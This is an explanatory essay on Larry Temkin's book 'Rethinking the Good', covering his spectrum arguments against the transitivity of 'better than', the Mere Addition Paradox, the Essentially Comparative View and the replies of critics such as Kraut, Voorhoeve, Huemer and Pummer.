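# Larry Temkin's "Rethinking the Good": its arguments, its critics and its bearing on effective altruism

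## What the book sets out to do, how it is organised and who has debated it

*Rethinking the Good* (2012), by the American philosopher Larry Temkin, is a work of moral philosophy about what makes one state of the world better or worse than another. Temkin claims that several beliefs almost everyone holds about better and worse outcomes cannot all be true. He was teaching at Rutgers University when the book came out and had already published *Inequality* (1993), on what makes inequality bad. In 2022 he published *Being Good in a World of Need*, on global poverty and effective altruism, the movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good.

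An *outcome*, in this debate, is a whole state of affairs that can rank as better or worse than another. Ranking outcomes does not settle what anyone ought to do. Richard Kraut, reviewing *Rethinking the Good* for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, explains that impartial observers should hope for the better of two outcomes, but whether a particular person should bring it about also depends on other things, such as that person's ties to the people involved. One outcome is *better, all things considered*, than another if it ranks higher once one has weighed every relevant factor, including well-being, equality, justice and freedom. *Transitivity* is the rule that A must be better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C.

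Most people find the rule obvious, and some philosophers think it is true by definition. John Broome holds that view, and Temkin recalls that Thomas Nagel, T. M. Scanlon and Derek Parfit all held it when Temkin was a graduate student. In *Rethinking the Good – A Small Taste*, an article based on a lecture about the book, Temkin (2014) accepts that anyone may use "better" so that it is transitive by stipulation, but he uses the word differently. In his sense, A is better than B if, from an impartial point of view, there is most reason to rank A above B, given everything that bears on comparing those two. Whether such a relation is transitive depends on what the reasons are like, and he thinks the meaning of a word cannot settle that.

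### Why transitivity matters

People rely on the rule all the time without noticing. Temkin's example is a buyer who has narrowed the choice to seven cars. The buyer drives the first two, compares them on price, mileage, reliability, comfort and other factors, and rejects the worse one. The buyer then drives the third car, compares it with the better of the first two, and so on. This takes six comparisons, whereas comparing every car with every other would take twenty-one.

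The shortcut is safe only if a discarded car cannot beat the eventual winner, which transitivity guarantees. Suppose transitivity fails, so that A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The car a buyer ends up with then depends on the order of the test drives. A buyer who starts with A and B ends up with C, one who starts with B and C ends up with A, and one who starts with A and C ends up with B.

Alex Voorhoeve (2013), in *Vaulting Intuition*, thinks giving up transitivity causes a worse problem than lost convenience. If the options form a cycle, each is worse than some other, so a person who refuses to take anything worse than an available alternative cannot choose at all. Transitivity is also a premise of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, on which much of economics relies.

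Temkin believes he once faced a cycle when deciding whether to buy a fireplace. He could pay $800 for one in his den, pay $1,100 for a double-sided one that would also warm his study, or do without. The double-sided one seemed worth the extra $300, and the plain one seemed worth $800, yet $1,100 seemed too much for something he would seldom use. Kraut is understandably unpersuaded. Temkin did not know how often he would light the fire or what else the money might do for him, and that ignorance explains his circular judgements at least as well as a real cycle in the values does. Temkin gives everyday cases like this one only a few pages. The book's main arguments came from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist.

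### Where the arguments came from

In Part Four of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagined at least ten billion people, all with excellent lives. If a greater total of well-being is always better, then some much larger population must be better, even though its members "have lives that are barely worth living". For example, if ten billion people each have a well-being of 100, their total is one trillion, but two trillion people at level 1 have twice that. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion, and most people who encounter it do find it repugnant.

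One could just deny that totals decide the matter. Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox makes that exit harder to use, because it heads for the same place by steps that seem harmless to people who care about much more than totals. Take three outcomes (the numbers are again invented):

- In A, ten people live at level 100.
- In A+, the same ten live at level 100, and ten others, whose existence makes no difference to the first ten, live at level 50.
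- In B, twenty people all live at level 80.

A+ does not seem worse than A, since the extra people have lives worth living and their existence makes nobody worse off. B seems better than A+ because it has more total well-being (1,600 against 1,500) and that well-being is shared equally. But many people also judge B to be worse than A. By transitivity, if A is better than B and B is better than A+, then A is better than A+, which contradicts the first judgment. Someone who avoids the contradiction by ranking B above A faces the same argument again starting from B, and repeating it leads eventually to a population whose lives are barely worth living.

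Temkin's response, in his 1987 article "Intransitivity and the Mere Addition Paradox", was to turn on the rule that makes the judgments clash. Michael Weber (2007), in *Is equality essentially comparative?*, identifies the crux as a view about equality: the same inequality can count differently depending on the alternative. The gap between the two groups in A+ might be no objection when the alternative is A, where the worse-off group would not exist, and a serious one when the alternative is B, where the same number of people live as equals. (Weber rejects that view of equality, and the argument with it.)

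Prompted by Temkin's article, Stuart Rachels then found a quite different argument for the same conclusion, one that doesn't involve adding people or depend on a view about equality. He developed it in 1993 and published it in 1998 as "Counterexamples to the Transitivity of Better Than". It was the first *spectrum argument*, which uses a series of outcomes where each seems slightly worse than the one before, yet the last seems better than the first. In the version Temkin likes to present to audiences, the series starts with two years of torture and ends with one extra mosquito bite a month for a very long life. Temkin calls Rachels's argument entirely original and the strongest case against transitivity that anyone had made at the time. Temkin's own first published version was "A Continuum Argument for Intransitivity" (1996).

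Temkin developed much of the book in earlier articles. The bibliography in Philosophie.ch's *Larry S. Temkin* includes a 1997 essay with the same title as the book, a 2001 paper on worries about expected utility theory, and a 2005 paper whose title he reused for chapter 3.

### What Temkin claims, exactly

For years Temkin argued that "better than" is not a transitive relation. He now says that this was too strong, and describes his arguments as a series of *impossibility arguments*, each of which shows that a set of attractive premises cannot all be true but leaves open which one is false. In the spectrum arguments, one premise is transitivity. Another, the First Standard View, is that a harm can be outweighed by a slightly smaller one that affects many more people or lasts much longer. A third, the Second Standard View, is that no number of trivial harms outweighs a sufficiently serious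 one. Temkin's précis for a *Symposium on Larry Temkin's Rethinking the Good* (2015) adds an empirical premise, in effect that harms come in a series with small enough steps.

Temkin compares himself to a juggler with more fragile and valuable balls than he can keep in the air. The juggler decides to drop the first ball, but he cannot bear to see it fall, so he snatches it back and lets go of the second. The same happens with the second and the third, until he finds himself dropping the first again.

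According to the publisher's description of *Rethinking the Good*, Temkin is neutral on which belief to give up. Kraut agrees, and describes the attitude Temkin recommends, at least until philosophers have done more work, as "honest bafflement". Voorhoeve instead treats the book as a case against transitivity. Both readings have some support. Temkin does leave the verdict open, but most readers had thought transitivity the safest premise, and he lowers its standing by treating it as no more secure than two intuitions about pain. When he answered critics in *Rethinking Rethinking the Good* (2015), he stressed how much we would have to give up to keep transitivity, as well as the danger of choosing too early.

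### How the book is organised

The published book has fourteen chapters and a little over 600 pages. Some booksellers list fifteen chapters, with an extra chapter 6, "From Infant to Fertilized Ovum", that raises the number of every later chapter by one. Temkin's own chapter references and Voorhoeve's review both match the list of fourteen.

After an introduction, chapters 2 to 5 develop the spectrum arguments. Chapter 2 is about trade-offs between different people. Chapter 3 discusses a principle that forbids adding up very small benefits when one could instead help a single badly-off person a great deal. Chapters 4 and 5 are about trade-offs within a single life. Temkin first discusses a case from the philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart (1921), which compares a long and flourishing human life with an oyster-like existence that lasts as long as one likes. He then presents a spectrum of cases from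 torture to mosquito bites.

Chapters 6 and 7 deal with transitivity directly. Temkin considers what happens to transitivity when options are not fully comparable, and why someone who could be exploited by a *money pump* need not be irrational. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to someone with cyclic preferences, that returns them to where they started with less money. He also considers the proposal that describing the options more finely makes the cycles disappear. Chapter 8 is devoted to expected utility theory.

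In chapter 9 Temkin considers objections, including the charge that spectrum arguments are only the old puzzle of the bald man, in which losing a single hair never makes anyone bald, yet a man with no hair is bald. He turns to theory in chapters 10 to 12 and sets out two rival accounts of goodness. On the Internal Aspects View, how good an outcome is depends only on features of that outcome. On the Essentially Comparative View, the factors that count in judging an outcome can depend on what it is compared with. Chapter 13, "Juggling to Preserve Transitivity", comes just before the conclusion.

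The book is hard to navigate. Kraut counts six principles with the name "Standard View" and about forty others, though he is grateful for the sixteen-page summary at the end. In the blog post *Rethinking the Good, by Larry Temkin* (2012), Tyler Cowen repeats a story that the philosopher Shelly Kagan gave Temkin 117 single-spaced pages of comments on a draft, and complains that Temkin took them as an invitation to make the book longer.

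### Reviews and symposia

Cowen, an economist, still called the book the most important work in choice theory and social choice in some time, and said he now accepted much of a critique he had disagreed with twenty-two years earlier. Michael Huemer published a long critical essay in *Ethics* in 2013. Three journals then ran symposia, and Temkin replied in each.

The symposium in *Law, Ethics and Philosophy* (2014) grew out of a lecture Temkin gave at Pompeu Fabra University in 2012. It includes a response by Oscar Horta and Ingmar Persson's *Internal or External Grounds for the Nontransitivity of "Better/Worse than"* (2014). The *Analysis* symposium opens with Temkin's *Summary* (2014), followed by papers by Christian Coons and Melinda Roberts. Temkin's fifty-page reply to them appeared in the next issue.

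In 2015, the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* published discussions of the book by Véronique Munoz-Dardé, Jacob Ross, Leo Katz (*On Larry Temkin's Rethinking the Good*) and Kagan (*The Costs of Transitivity*). The previous issue had carried a separate essay, Dale Dorsey's *Trade-offs, Transitivity, and Temkin* (2015).

| Venue | Year | Critic | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* | 2012 | Kraut | Full of admiration; doubts that transitivity is a necessary truth, and that its failure would matter much in practice |
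| *Marginal Revolution* (blog) | 2012 | Cowen | Accepts much of the critique, but prefers partial rankings of whole societies to cycles |
| *Ethics* | 2013 | Huemer | Keeps transitivity and distrusts the intuitions against it |
| *Economics and Philosophy* | 2013 | Voorhoeve | Goodness may depend on the alternatives; transitivity survives anyway |
| *Law, Ethics and Philosophy* | 2014 | Horta | Defends the Internal Aspects View |
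| *Law, Ethics and Philosophy* | 2014 | Persson | Transitivity can fail even on the Internal Aspects View |
| *Analysis* | 2014 | Coons | Offers four ways of meeting the challenge |
| *Analysis* | 2014 | Roberts | Examines the Essentially Comparative View through wrongful life and Mere Addition |
| *Journal of Moral Philosophy* | 2015 | Dorsey | Temkin skips a step: how the basic values relate to one another |
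| *Journal of Moral Philosophy* | 2015 | Munoz-Dardé | Failures of transitivity differ from incommensurability |
| *Journal of Moral Philosophy* | 2015 | Katz | Social choice theory sheds light on the puzzles; fears for moral reasoning if Temkin is right |
| *Journal of Moral Philosophy* | 2015 | Ross | Rethinks the principle that outcomes are better or worse only through their effects on people |
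| *Journal of Moral Philosophy* | 2015 | Kagan | The beliefs do conflict; keeps transitivity, though one case involving infinity troubles him |

The critics disagree about whether there is an inconsistency to resolve. Kagan grants that there is, Voorhoeve thinks the conflict in the many-person cases disappears once one describes the options properly, and Dorsey thinks Temkin has not yet done enough to establish the inconsistency.

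Munoz-Dardé distinguishes failures of transitivity from incommensurability, where two options have no common measure, so neither is better and they are not equal. She also doubts Temkin's reading of John Rawls, who complained that utilitarians ignore the separateness of persons by treating one person's gain as making up for another's loss. In his 2015 reply, Temkin maintains that the Essentially Comparative View allows genuine comparisons. He denies that contractualism, which judges principles by whether people could justify them to one another, helps with his puzzles.

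Katz, a legal scholar, reads the book through social choice theory, the study of how to combine many rankings into one. The parallel is close. Suppose the car buyer cares equally about price, comfort and reliability, and the cars rank A, B, C on price, B, C, A on comfort, and C, A, B on reliability. Then A beats B on two of the three, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule meeting a few mild conditions can always turn such rankings into a single transitive one, and Cowen wishes Temkin had argued from that theorem because it would have been quicker. Temkin sees important differences between the economists' impossibility results and his own, but accepts that they may illuminate each other. He gives the example of a paradox of Amartya Sen's, in which giving each person the last word on some private matter conflicts with respecting what everyone prefers.

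Katz ends with a more general worry that transitivity is so closely tied to logical consistency that moral reasoning as a whole might not survive its loss. Temkin's reply to Horta contains part of an answer. He insists there that "better than" remains asymmetric, so if A is better than B in a given context, B is not also better than A. A three-way cycle does not break that rule, and it becomes a contradiction only if one also assumes transitivity, which is the premise in dispute.

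## Spectrum arguments: how three plausible beliefs come to conflict

The book states the First and Second Standard Views for benefits as well as harms, and with more conditions than the short versions include. In the wording Voorhoeve quotes, the First View generally favours a smaller benefit for more people only if the larger group is "sufficiently" larger, the benefits are not too different, and everyone starts from a similar position. The Second View applies only if one benefit is great enough and the other slight enough. It then favours giving the great one to relatively few people over giving the slight one to virtually any number.

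Kraut cites Temkin's example that it would be worse for fifty people to have a severe psychosis than for practically any number to catch a slight cold. He also notes that the two views do not conflict by themselves, because one covers harms of similar severity and the other covers harms that differ greatly in severity. A conflict arises when a series of small steps connects two harms that differ greatly.

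### From torture to mosquito bites

Temkin introduces the one-person case by asking people whether it would be better to have a pain of some intensity or a slightly milder one that lasts two, three or five times as long. Almost everyone prefers the shorter pain.

He then asks them to compare two very long lives. One contains fifteen mosquito bites a month and, at some point, two years of torture, during which the victim is awake eighteen to twenty hours a day and wishes to be dead. A pill then removes all memory of the torture, which has no other lasting effects. The other contains sixteen bites a month and no torture. Almost everyone prefers the second life, however long the lives are.

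Now imagine a series of lives, all with fifteen bites a month in the background. Life 1 also contains two years of torture. Life 2 contains six years of slightly less intense pain, Life 3 contains eighteen years of pain slightly milder again, and so on. In the last one, Life *n*, the pain amounts to one extra mosquito bite a month for most of a very long life. The contradiction then goes like this:

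1. Life 1 is better than Life 2, by the First Standard View.
2. Life 2 is better than Life 3, Life 3 is better than Life 4, and so on down to Life *n*, also by the First Standard View.
3. By transitivity, Life 1 is better than Life 3. Since Life 3 is better than Life 4, Life 1 is better than Life 4 too. Repeating this shows that Life 1 is better than Life *n*.
4. Life *n* is better than Life 1, by the Second Standard View.
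5. "Better than" is asymmetric, so lines 3 and 4 cannot both be true.

Only line 3 uses transitivity.

Voorhoeve objects that words like "sufficiently" and "virtually any number" are too vague for a strict deduction. Pummer (2017), in *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity*, avoids this vagueness by stating the trade-off premise precisely: for any pain of any length, any slightly less intense pain would be worse if it lasted long enough. He adds that a finite number of slight reductions in intensity leads from torture to the pain of a hangnail, which takes the place of the mosquito bite.

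"Slight" also has to mean the same thing at every step. If the premise guaranteed only that *some* milder pain would be worse, the drops in intensity might keep shrinking, for example from 100 to 60, 40, 30 and 25, and the series would approach 20 without getting near a hangnail. Pummer credits this point to Ken Binmore and Voorhoeve, and to Erik Carlson.

The many-person version replaces years with people. In the first outcome, ten people have depression at level eight, which makes them very seriously depressed about six days a week. In the second, fifty people have it at level seven, which is a little less bad and affects them five days a week. The second outcome seems worse, and Kraut suggests that anyone who doubts this should increase the fifty to a thousand or two thousand. The series continues until an enormous number of people feel "pretty down once a month". Each outcome seems worse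 than the one before, but the last seems better than the first.

### Do people hold both beliefs?

Temkin asked his two questions at a lecture attended by about forty people. All of them preferred the shorter pain, and all but one preferred the extra mosquito bite to the torture. He has asked thousands of people and estimates that over 95% give the usual answer to each question. If that is right, at least 90% give both usual answers. But this is an informal estimate based on people who came to hear a philosopher, and he asks about the shorter pain in general terms, without taking anyone through the series. A person could accept the general claim and still reject a particular step.

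Voorhoeve says that the only relevant study he knew of in 2013 found that a minority of respondents held both beliefs. That study, Cowell, Fleurbaey and Tungodden's *The Tyranny Puzzle in Welfare Economics* (2010), asked about two forms of "tyranny" in the distribution of income: giving the worst-off absolute priority over everyone else, and sacrificing the worst-off for small gains to many well-off people. But the paper's own summary is that a majority rejected both. The two reports are compatible if a majority rejected each tyranny but fewer than half of respondents rejected both. In any case, answers about income might not carry over to torture.

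The many-person case now has better evidence. Luptakova and Voorhoeve (2023), in *How Do People Balance Death against Lesser Burdens?*, asked a representative sample of 389 people in the UK which of two groups of patients to cure. Even when the groups were the same size, 44% did not always favour the group with the worse illness. Among the rest, only a fifth gave answers that fit unlimited adding-up, the view that enough cases of toenail fungus would outweigh a young person's death. More than half gave answers that fit limited adding-up, the view that enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh the death but no number of cases of toenail fungus could.

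That limited kind of adding-up combines the two Standard Views. So Temkin's pair of beliefs is common, and is the most popular position among people who consistently favour the worse-off group. But "more than half" of 56% might be less than a third of the whole sample, far below 95%. Luptakova and Voorhoeve also point out that the Dutch healthcare system applies something like the Second Standard View, since very small health burdens do not give people a claim on money that could pay for life-saving treatment.

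### The bald man

Many philosophers suspect that the torture series is a sorites argument, like the puzzle of the bald man. Philosophers agree that the puzzle contains a mistake, and they don't take it as a reason to revise the logic of "better than". If the torture series contains the same mistake, it doesn't give us a reason to reject transitivity either.

Temkin denies that his argument makes the same mistake as the bald-man argument, and Kraut thinks his defence succeeds completely. The bald-man argument applies the label "not bald" to each man because he hardly differs from the one before. In the torture series, each step is a new comparison between two lives that differ greatly in how long the pain lasts, and one of them seems clearly worse. Kraut adds that the equivalent way to reject Temkin's argument would be to deny the First Standard View, and that facts about hair give us no reason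 to do so. Someone might deny it because it conflicts with the Second Standard View and transitivity, but Temkin would accept that, since he claims only that we must give up at least one of the three.

Qizilbash (2005), in *Transitivity and vagueness*, uses vagueness more subtly. He wants to keep both transitivity and "discontinuity", an idea he develops from James Griffin's work. Discontinuity is roughly the idea that enough of one good can outrank any amount of another. On an approach like this, the line between pains that ruin a life and pains that merely annoy is blurred, so somewhere in the series it is not definitely true that the longer, milder pain is worse. Nobody can say exactly where, which would explain why every step looks fine on its own.

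*Incommensurability and vagueness in spectrum arguments* (Handfield and Rabinowicz, 2018) considers this alongside another option, that some neighbouring pains have no common measure. Pummer objects to close relatives of the second option. These views imply that, for some neighbouring pains, the milder one could last a million times as long as the other and still not be worse, although the difference in intensity is barely noticeable. He finds this only slightly easier to believe than that the much longer pain is better.

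### Can we trust these judgements?

Other critics accept that people make these judgements but doubt that the judgements are reliable. Voorhoeve (2008) offers a psychological explanation in *Heuristics and biases in a purported counter-example*: when two options are similar in one respect, people attend to the respect in which they differ. Neighbouring pains have almost the same intensity, so people focus on length and probably give it too much weight. Torture and mosquito bites differ enormously in intensity, so people focus on that instead. Studies of painful experiences have also found that people give duration surprisingly little weight unless something draws their attention to it. Given these tendencies, we would expect the cycle Temkin reports, whatever the truth about value. Voorhoeve does not say which judgement is mistaken, only that at least one is suspect.

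Temkin replies by asking whether Voorhoeve would really choose four years of pain at −596 over two years at −597, on a scale where −597 is very intense. Presumably he would not. But with steps that small, the series needs hundreds of them, and if the pain lasts twice as long at each step, the durations soon become absurd. Starting from two years, the duration exceeds the age of the universe after thirty-three doublings. Huemer's version has a hundred experiences, starting with one year of torture, and the last goes on for 2⁹⁹ years, or about 6 × 10²⁹.

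Voorhoeve thinks this matters because of what it takes to remain the same person. He cites David Lewis's view that a person survives only as long as their memories, beliefs and aims stay sufficiently connected, so a human being who lived as long as Methuselah would not be one person throughout. It would then be unclear who has a self-interested stake in that whole life. We could imagine creatures whose minds change much more slowly, but we would have less reason to trust our sense of what is good for them.

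Temkin tries to shorten the series by analogy with height. A man of 5'2" is very short and a man of 6'4" is very tall, but only seven two-inch steps separate them. If seven small steps also led from torture to a mosquito bite, seven doublings would turn one year of torture into just 128 years of bites. Voorhoeve replies that Temkin does nothing to support the analogy, and that the example shows at most something about height. With only seven steps, each drop in intensity would have to cover about a seventh of the distance from torture to a mosquito bite, and it is far from obvious that doubling the duration would make up for a drop that large.

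The many-person version is a better answer, because nobody in it has to live for an unusually long time. How big the numbers get depends on the exchange rate. If each group is five times as large as the one before, the depression series reaches 781,250 people by level one, about the population of a large city. At a hundred times, it reaches a quadrillion, far more people than have ever lived. Voorhoeve also notes that people tend to undervalue saving large numbers, so the worry about bias remains.

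Huemer is more specific about where the mistake is. He thinks people often judge how bad something is by how much aversion they feel when they imagine it. A billion years of pain is a thousand times as long as a million years, but nobody can feel a thousand times as much aversion to it. Intuition therefore underrates long durations and large populations, which undermines the Second Standard View. Huemer trusts transitivity more because it doesn't depend on such feelings.

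Total utilitarians, who rank outcomes by their sum of well-being, also reject the Second Standard View. Temkin calls their position "admirably consistent" but finds its consequences incredible. It implies that if enough people each got one lick of a lollipop, that could make up for an innocent person's years of agony followed by a slow and lonely death. He thinks we care about how well-being and suffering affect people's lives as well as about the totals, and that mosquito bites affect a life very little, however many there are. This reason for the Second Standard View doesn't depend on the strength of anyone's feelings, so Huemer's explanation can't refute the view by itself, though it does weaken the support the view gets from people's horrified reactions to cases.

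### A conflict without transitivity

Pummer grants that each of Temkin's premises is plausible on its own, but he objects that they are implausible together, even to someone who has never heard of transitivity.

Pummer compares every pain in the series with the same thing, two years of torture. Three years of torture are worse than two. He argues that if some length of one pain is worse than two years of torture, then some much greater length of a slightly milder pain is too. Repeating this step down the series leads to the conclusion that some number of years with a hangnail is worse than two years of torture. That contradicts the Second Standard View, and the argument doesn't use transitivity.

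To avoid this result, one has to say that somewhere in the series, a barely perceptible drop in intensity takes us from a pain that would be worse than two years of torture if it lasted long enough to one that would not be worse however long it lasted. Pummer calls this *hypersensitivity* to intensity. Anyone who accepts the First Standard View already thinks that extra length can make up for a slight drop in intensity when we compare neighbouring pains in the series. It is hard to see why extra length would stop doing so when we compare each of them with torture.

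Pummer has two replies to the suspicion that his principle just reintroduces transitivity. He points out that transitivity implies the principle but not the other way round, because the principle covers only pains that differ slightly in intensity. He also thinks the principle's appeal is different, and more like that of treating like cases alike.

A believer in the Essentially Comparative View has a better objection. On that view, length might matter a great deal between neighbouring options and much less when one of the options is torture, so we should expect the asymmetry Pummer finds odd. Pummer replies that Temkin defends the Essentially Comparative View and still finds transitivity plausible, so Temkin should find Pummer's principle plausible too. This reply works against Temkin but would not persuade someone already confident that transitivity fails.

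Pummer thinks the series gives us a weak reason to reject transitivity, which is not enough given how strong the case for transitivity is. He agrees with Temkin that the original argument is not a sorites, but says his own version is one. He suggests that people who call Temkin's argument a sorites are noticing the connection between the two arguments.

This leaves open which of the other beliefs to give up. In *A radical rejection of spectrum arguments*, Andersson (2026) distinguishes conservative and radical ways of rejecting the belief about trading quality against quantity. He argues the radical way is more plausible, even though it seems to depart further from the intuition behind that belief.

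### How the values fit together

Dorsey thinks Temkin skipped a step by not explaining how the things that are good in themselves relate to one another, including the goods in a person's life and impersonal goods.

Suppose torture takes away someone's ability to pursue any projects at all, a mosquito bite only reduces comfort, and no amount of comfort can make up for losing all one's projects. Then at some stage in the series projects would no longer be at stake, and the First Standard View would fail there for a principled reason. But people can lose their projects by degrees, so one could probably build a new series around that stage. Still, Dorsey is right that intuitions about pairs of cases do not settle what makes the pains bad.

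One specific proposal about how values combine is to cap the value of well-being. Well-being could then add only so much value to an outcome, and each further bit would add less as the total approached the limit. The vast population in the Repugnant Conclusion would have little or no advantage over the smaller one, so other ideals could make it the worse outcome without violating transitivity.

Huemer has three objections:

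- With a single cap, consider a huge population whose members all have the same low level of well-being. In a second outcome the worst-off are at that level and everyone else is better off. Both outcomes are close to the cap, but the first has perfect equality, so it comes out better. That is hard to accept when the second is worse for nobody and better for almost everyone.
- With separate caps for different levels of well-being, take the unequal population again and raise everyone to the level of its best-off member. The unequal outcome had value from several levels, each close to its own cap, and now there is value from only one. So raising everyone to the top makes things worse.
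- With either kind of cap, the value of having a child depends on how many other people have ever lived and how well their lives went. Would-be parents would have a reason to study the ancient Egyptians.

Someone who gives equality no value of its own can escape the first objection, but not the third.

Caps on the badness of pain face a problem that Pummer credits to Caspar Hare. Suppose you are about to toss a coin. If it lands heads, you die at once, and if it lands tails, you are in pain for a very long time and then die. Someone offers you a deal that gives you a candy bar before you die if the coin lands heads, but makes the pain last many times longer if it lands tails. If the original pain is close to the cap, prolonging it adds almost nothing to its badness, so the cap implies that you should take the deal no matter how many times longer the pain lasts.

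### Odd and even pains

Huemer uses a dominance argument against the cycle itself. He imagines a hundred experiences, from E1, a year of the worst torture, to E100, an immensely long period of barely noticeable discomfort. A defender of intransitivity says that each experience is worse than the one before it and that E1 is worse than E100. Huemer then compares having all the odd-numbered experiences with having all the even-numbered ones.

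If we start with the odd-numbered collection and exchange E1 for E2, E3 for E4, and so on up to E99 for E100, every exchange is for the worse, so the even-numbered collection seems worse. If we instead start with the even-numbered collection and exchange E100 for E1, E2 for E3, E4 for E5, and so on up to E98 for E99, every exchange is again for the worse. The odd-numbered collection now seems worse, but the two collections cannot each be worse than the other.

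The argument relies on *dominance*, the principle that one collection is worse than another if we can pair off their members so that each member of the first is worse than its partner in the second. A defender of intransitivity has to deny this principle, because giving up one of the judgements about the pains would remove the cycle, and Temkin insists that "better than" is asymmetric.

Denying dominance is less desperate than it sounds, because another of Temkin's cases already gives us reason to doubt it. Suppose there are 1,010 people, and we must either inflict 1,000 days of pain on one of them or inflict one day on each of them. Most people would spread the pain, even though this adds ten days to the total. Now suppose we face this choice 1,000 times, with a different person threatened with the 1,000 days each time. If we always spread the pain, all 1,010 people suffer for 1,000 days.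 If we never spread it, only 1,000 people do. Always spreading the pain therefore leads to a worse outcome, even though spreading it seemed better in each choice.

Dominance fails here because how much each day of pain matters depends on the other days. One day of pain barely disrupts a life, but a day that comes on top of 999 others is part of almost three years of misery. A similar explanation is much harder to find for the odd and even pains. A defender of intransitivity would have to explain how the pains in each collection affect one another, and why that stops fifty changes for the worse from adding up to a worse collection.

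## Whether an outcome's goodness depends on what it is compared with

Temkin also offers an account of why transitivity might fail, and it turns on a disagreement about what goodness is.

On the *Internal Aspects View*, one judges an outcome by looking at its own well-being, equality, justice and so on, giving each its due weight and allowing for the ways they affect one another, without considering any alternative. Temkin pictures the verdict as a number, such as 1,013 units of goodness. (Someone who thinks value is imprecise could use a range, such as 1,003 to 1,023.)

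Transitivity then follows from arithmetic. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A's number is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's. A's number is therefore higher than C's, so A is better than C. For the same reason, two equally good outcomes must compare in the same way with any third outcome, and adding a third option cannot change how A compares with B.

On the *Essentially Comparative View*, the factors that count in judging an outcome, and how much they count, can depend on the outcome it is compared with. A might beat B on everything that matters for comparing those two, and B might beat C on everything that matters for comparing them, but A might still not be better than C, because different factors might matter in that comparison. Temkin's two Standard Views work like this, since length counts for more in some comparisons in the torture series than in others. The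 Essentially Comparative View doesn't rule out cycles, but it doesn't imply that they exist.

Temkin thinks many popular ideals are comparative, including the best versions of maximin, which judges outcomes by how the worst-off fare. The most detailed example in his 2014 article is about creating people.

### Making people happy and making happy people

Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we favour "making people happy" but are neutral about "making happy people". Temkin's *Narrow Person-Affecting View* extends this idea. On this view, we should want the people who will exist whatever we choose to be as well off as possible. We should ignore the well-being of people who will exist only if we make certain choices, except that we should avoid harming them. An outcome harms such a person only if they would be better off in another available outcome, and the size of the harm depends on how much better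 off they would be in the available outcome that is best for them.

Temkin applies the view to these outcomes, in which each group has ten billion people and every life is well worth living:

| Outcome | A people | C people | D people |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1000 | – | – |
| IV | 1100 | 800 | – |
| V | 800 | 1100 | – |
| VI | 800 | – | 1100 |

Suppose the world is now at I, and the A people could settle a second planet in one of three ways. The Narrow Person-Affecting View then has these implications:

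- IV and V are equally good. The A people are 300 better off in IV and the C people are 300 better off in V. The C people exist either way, so their interests count as much as anyone's.
- V and VI are equally good. The A people are at 800 in both. The C people exist only in V and the D people only in VI, so neither outcome harms the people it creates.
- IV is better than VI. The A people are 300 better off in IV. The C people are only at 800 there, but in VI they would not exist, so IV does not harm them. The D people's happy lives count for nothing in favour of VI.

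So IV and V are equally good, and V and VI are equally good, yet IV is better than VI, which means "equally good" is not transitive. "Better than" is not transitive either. IV is better than I, because the A people gain 100 and nobody is harmed. I is better than V, because the A people would lose 200 in V and creating happy people does not make up for that loss. If "better than" were transitive, IV would be better than V, but they are equally good.

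The Internal Aspects View cannot support these judgments if only the number of people at each level matters. IV, V and VI each have ten billion people at 1100 and ten billion at 800, for a total of 19 trillion and an average of 950. All three therefore rank above I by total and below it by average. Temkin finds it hard to believe that IV is worse than I, since everyone from I is better off in IV and everyone else there has a good life.

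Temkin admits that the Narrow Person-Affecting View is implausible in some cases, including Parfit's Non-Identity Problem. For example, a couple could have a child now, with a life at level 500, or wait three months and have a different child, with a life at 900. The child they would have now could not have had a better life, so having that child harms nobody and the view gives no reason to wait, but most people think there is a strong reason. Temkin responds that the view holds only for a certain range of cases. A defender of transitivity can then ask why the choice between IV, V and VI should fall inside that range. Ross's contribution to the 2015 symposium deals with the related problem of how to formulate and classify person-affecting principles.

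### Better outcomes or better choices?

Horta (2014) calls the book "a true milestone" but defends the Internal Aspects View. He suggests that person-affecting principles might determine what we ought to do without determining which outcome is better. He describes three such principles, which give priority to people who actually exist, to people who will exist in whichever outcome comes first, or to people whose identity is already settled.

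In *Reply to Horta*, Temkin (2014) agrees about these three and gives an argument for Horta's point. Suppose the A people exist at a middling level of well-being. Either they rise and a new group, the B people, comes into existence at a low level, or they sink and the B people come into existence at a high level. Horta's principles favour raising the A people. But if the B people had existed first, the same principles would favour raising them instead. So the principles cannot show which of the two outcomes is better in itself.

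One could say the same about the Narrow Person-Affecting View. The A people would have a reason to bring about IV rather than VI, but the two outcomes would be equally good. Temkin's best answer comes from cases involving infinitely many people, where nobody has to act and an onlooker only has to decide what to hope for.

### Infinite populations

Temkin first imagines two worlds that God might create. In W1, everyone spends their first day in Hell and then goes to Heaven forever. One person arrives on day 1, two more on day 2, six more on day 3 and eighteen more on day 4. In W2, the same people arrive on the same days, but they spend their first day in Heaven and then go to Hell forever. A day in Heaven is as good as a day in Hell is bad.

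W2 seems better on every day. On day 4, for example, W1 has nine people in Heaven and eighteen in Hell, while W2 has eighteen in Heaven and nine in Hell. But W1 is better for every person, since everyone in it spends one day in Hell and an eternity in Heaven. So being better on every day and being better for every person cannot both be enough to make an outcome better. Temkin is sure that W1 is better, and concludes that we have to consider how people's lives go as well as how much happiness and suffering there is.

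The conflict depends on time never ending. If both worlds ended after day 4, W1 would contain 27 person-days in Hell and 13 in Heaven, and W2 the reverse. W1 would also no longer be better for everyone, because its eighteen newest people would have lived only in Hell.

Another pair of cases challenges the Internal Aspects View more directly. O1 contains an endless series of people at levels −1, −2, −3 and so on, all with lives worse than not existing. O2 has a similar series at −11, −12, −13 and so on. If the two outcomes contain different people, O1 seems at least as good. But suppose everyone in O2 would be ten levels worse off in O1, so that the person at −11 would be at −21, and O1 would also contain twenty extra miserable people. Now O2 seems better, though the levels in each outcome are the same.

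Temkin uses the same device against the transitivity of "equally good". O3, O4 and O5 all have people at levels −1, −2, −3 and so on. Nobody in O3 exists in O4 or O5, so O3 seems equal to each of them. But everyone in O5 also exists in O4, where they are ten levels lower, so O5 seems better than O4.

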